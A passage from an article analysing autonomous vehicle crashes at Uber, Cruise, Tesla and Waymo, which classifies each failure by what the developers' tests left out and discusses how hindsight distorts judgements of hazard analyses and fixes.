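| Cruise's pull-over | Different responses to different crashes | A person trapped under the car | Probably tested too narrowly |
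| Tesla's visibility alerts | Cameras with a degraded view | Alerts too late to be useful | Too narrow or ignored; Tesla's records should show which |
| Waymo's August release | School buses, and blocking a priority vehicle | A conflict between the two rules | Tested too narrowly |
| Waymo's January pass | A car unsure about a bus's signals | A wrong answer from remote staff | Probably tested too narrowly |

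This classification works better for individual decisions than for whole crashes. Uber's engineers left out one condition and knowingly accepted another, so a single label for the crash would hide one of those decisions.

Whether a developer had imagined an event also depends on how broadly someone describes it. Uber's engineers had certainly imagined a pedestrian, though apparently not one crossing in the middle of the block. Cruise's had imagined a collision, but perhaps not one that left a person under the car. Any missed event can be described broadly enough to be a variant of something the developer tested, or narrowly enough that nobody has ever imagined it. Estimates of how many kinds of event remain unseen have the same problem.

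Identifying what the tests held constant is useful because engineers can then vary that factor in every scenario, including those unrelated to the crash. Uber's tests seem to have kept the place where people cross fixed. Cruise's tests perhaps did not vary the position of the person after the impact, and Waymo's may not have varied whether the remote worker answered correctly.

### The risk of hindsight

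The people who made these judgements all knew the outcome. Suppose a developer lists 2,000 possible hazards, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious crash in the next year. It should expect about two such crashes. After the first, investigators find the hazard on the list, marked "unlikely" and never tested, and conclude that the company ignored a warning. But the hazard was in fact unlikely to cause a crash, and nearly all the others marked the same way caused none. Before blaming the company, investigators should find out how many similar warnings it had, how it chose between them, and what it would have cost to deal with this one.

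By that standard, the criticism of Uber holds up. Every driver knows that people cross roads outside crosswalks at night, so a competent hazard analysis would have included it without a crash to prompt it. Cruise deserves more sympathy for not foreseeing its crash, since few people would have predicted a pedestrian thrown from the next lane. The car's response is harder to excuse, because a rule to stay still after hitting a person would have been easy to add and would have covered many crashes that nobody had predicted.

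Judging Waymo's conduct after November 2025 requires little hindsight. The violations showed that the problem continued, and the Austin school district asked the company to keep its cars off the streets in the mornings and afternoons of school days. Waymo kept operating. Its cars had not hit anyone while passing a bus, which is a reasonable argument for a limited response, but that argument weakened as the violations continued.

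Hindsight can also make a fix look better than it is, as with Uber's result for the Tempe crossing. In a fairer check, engineers freeze the new software and a separate team tests it on crossings the engineers have never seen, varying the pedestrians' walking speeds and loads and the lighting. If the software brakes late in some of these tests, the engineers have corrected its response to the original crash but not the underlying weakness.
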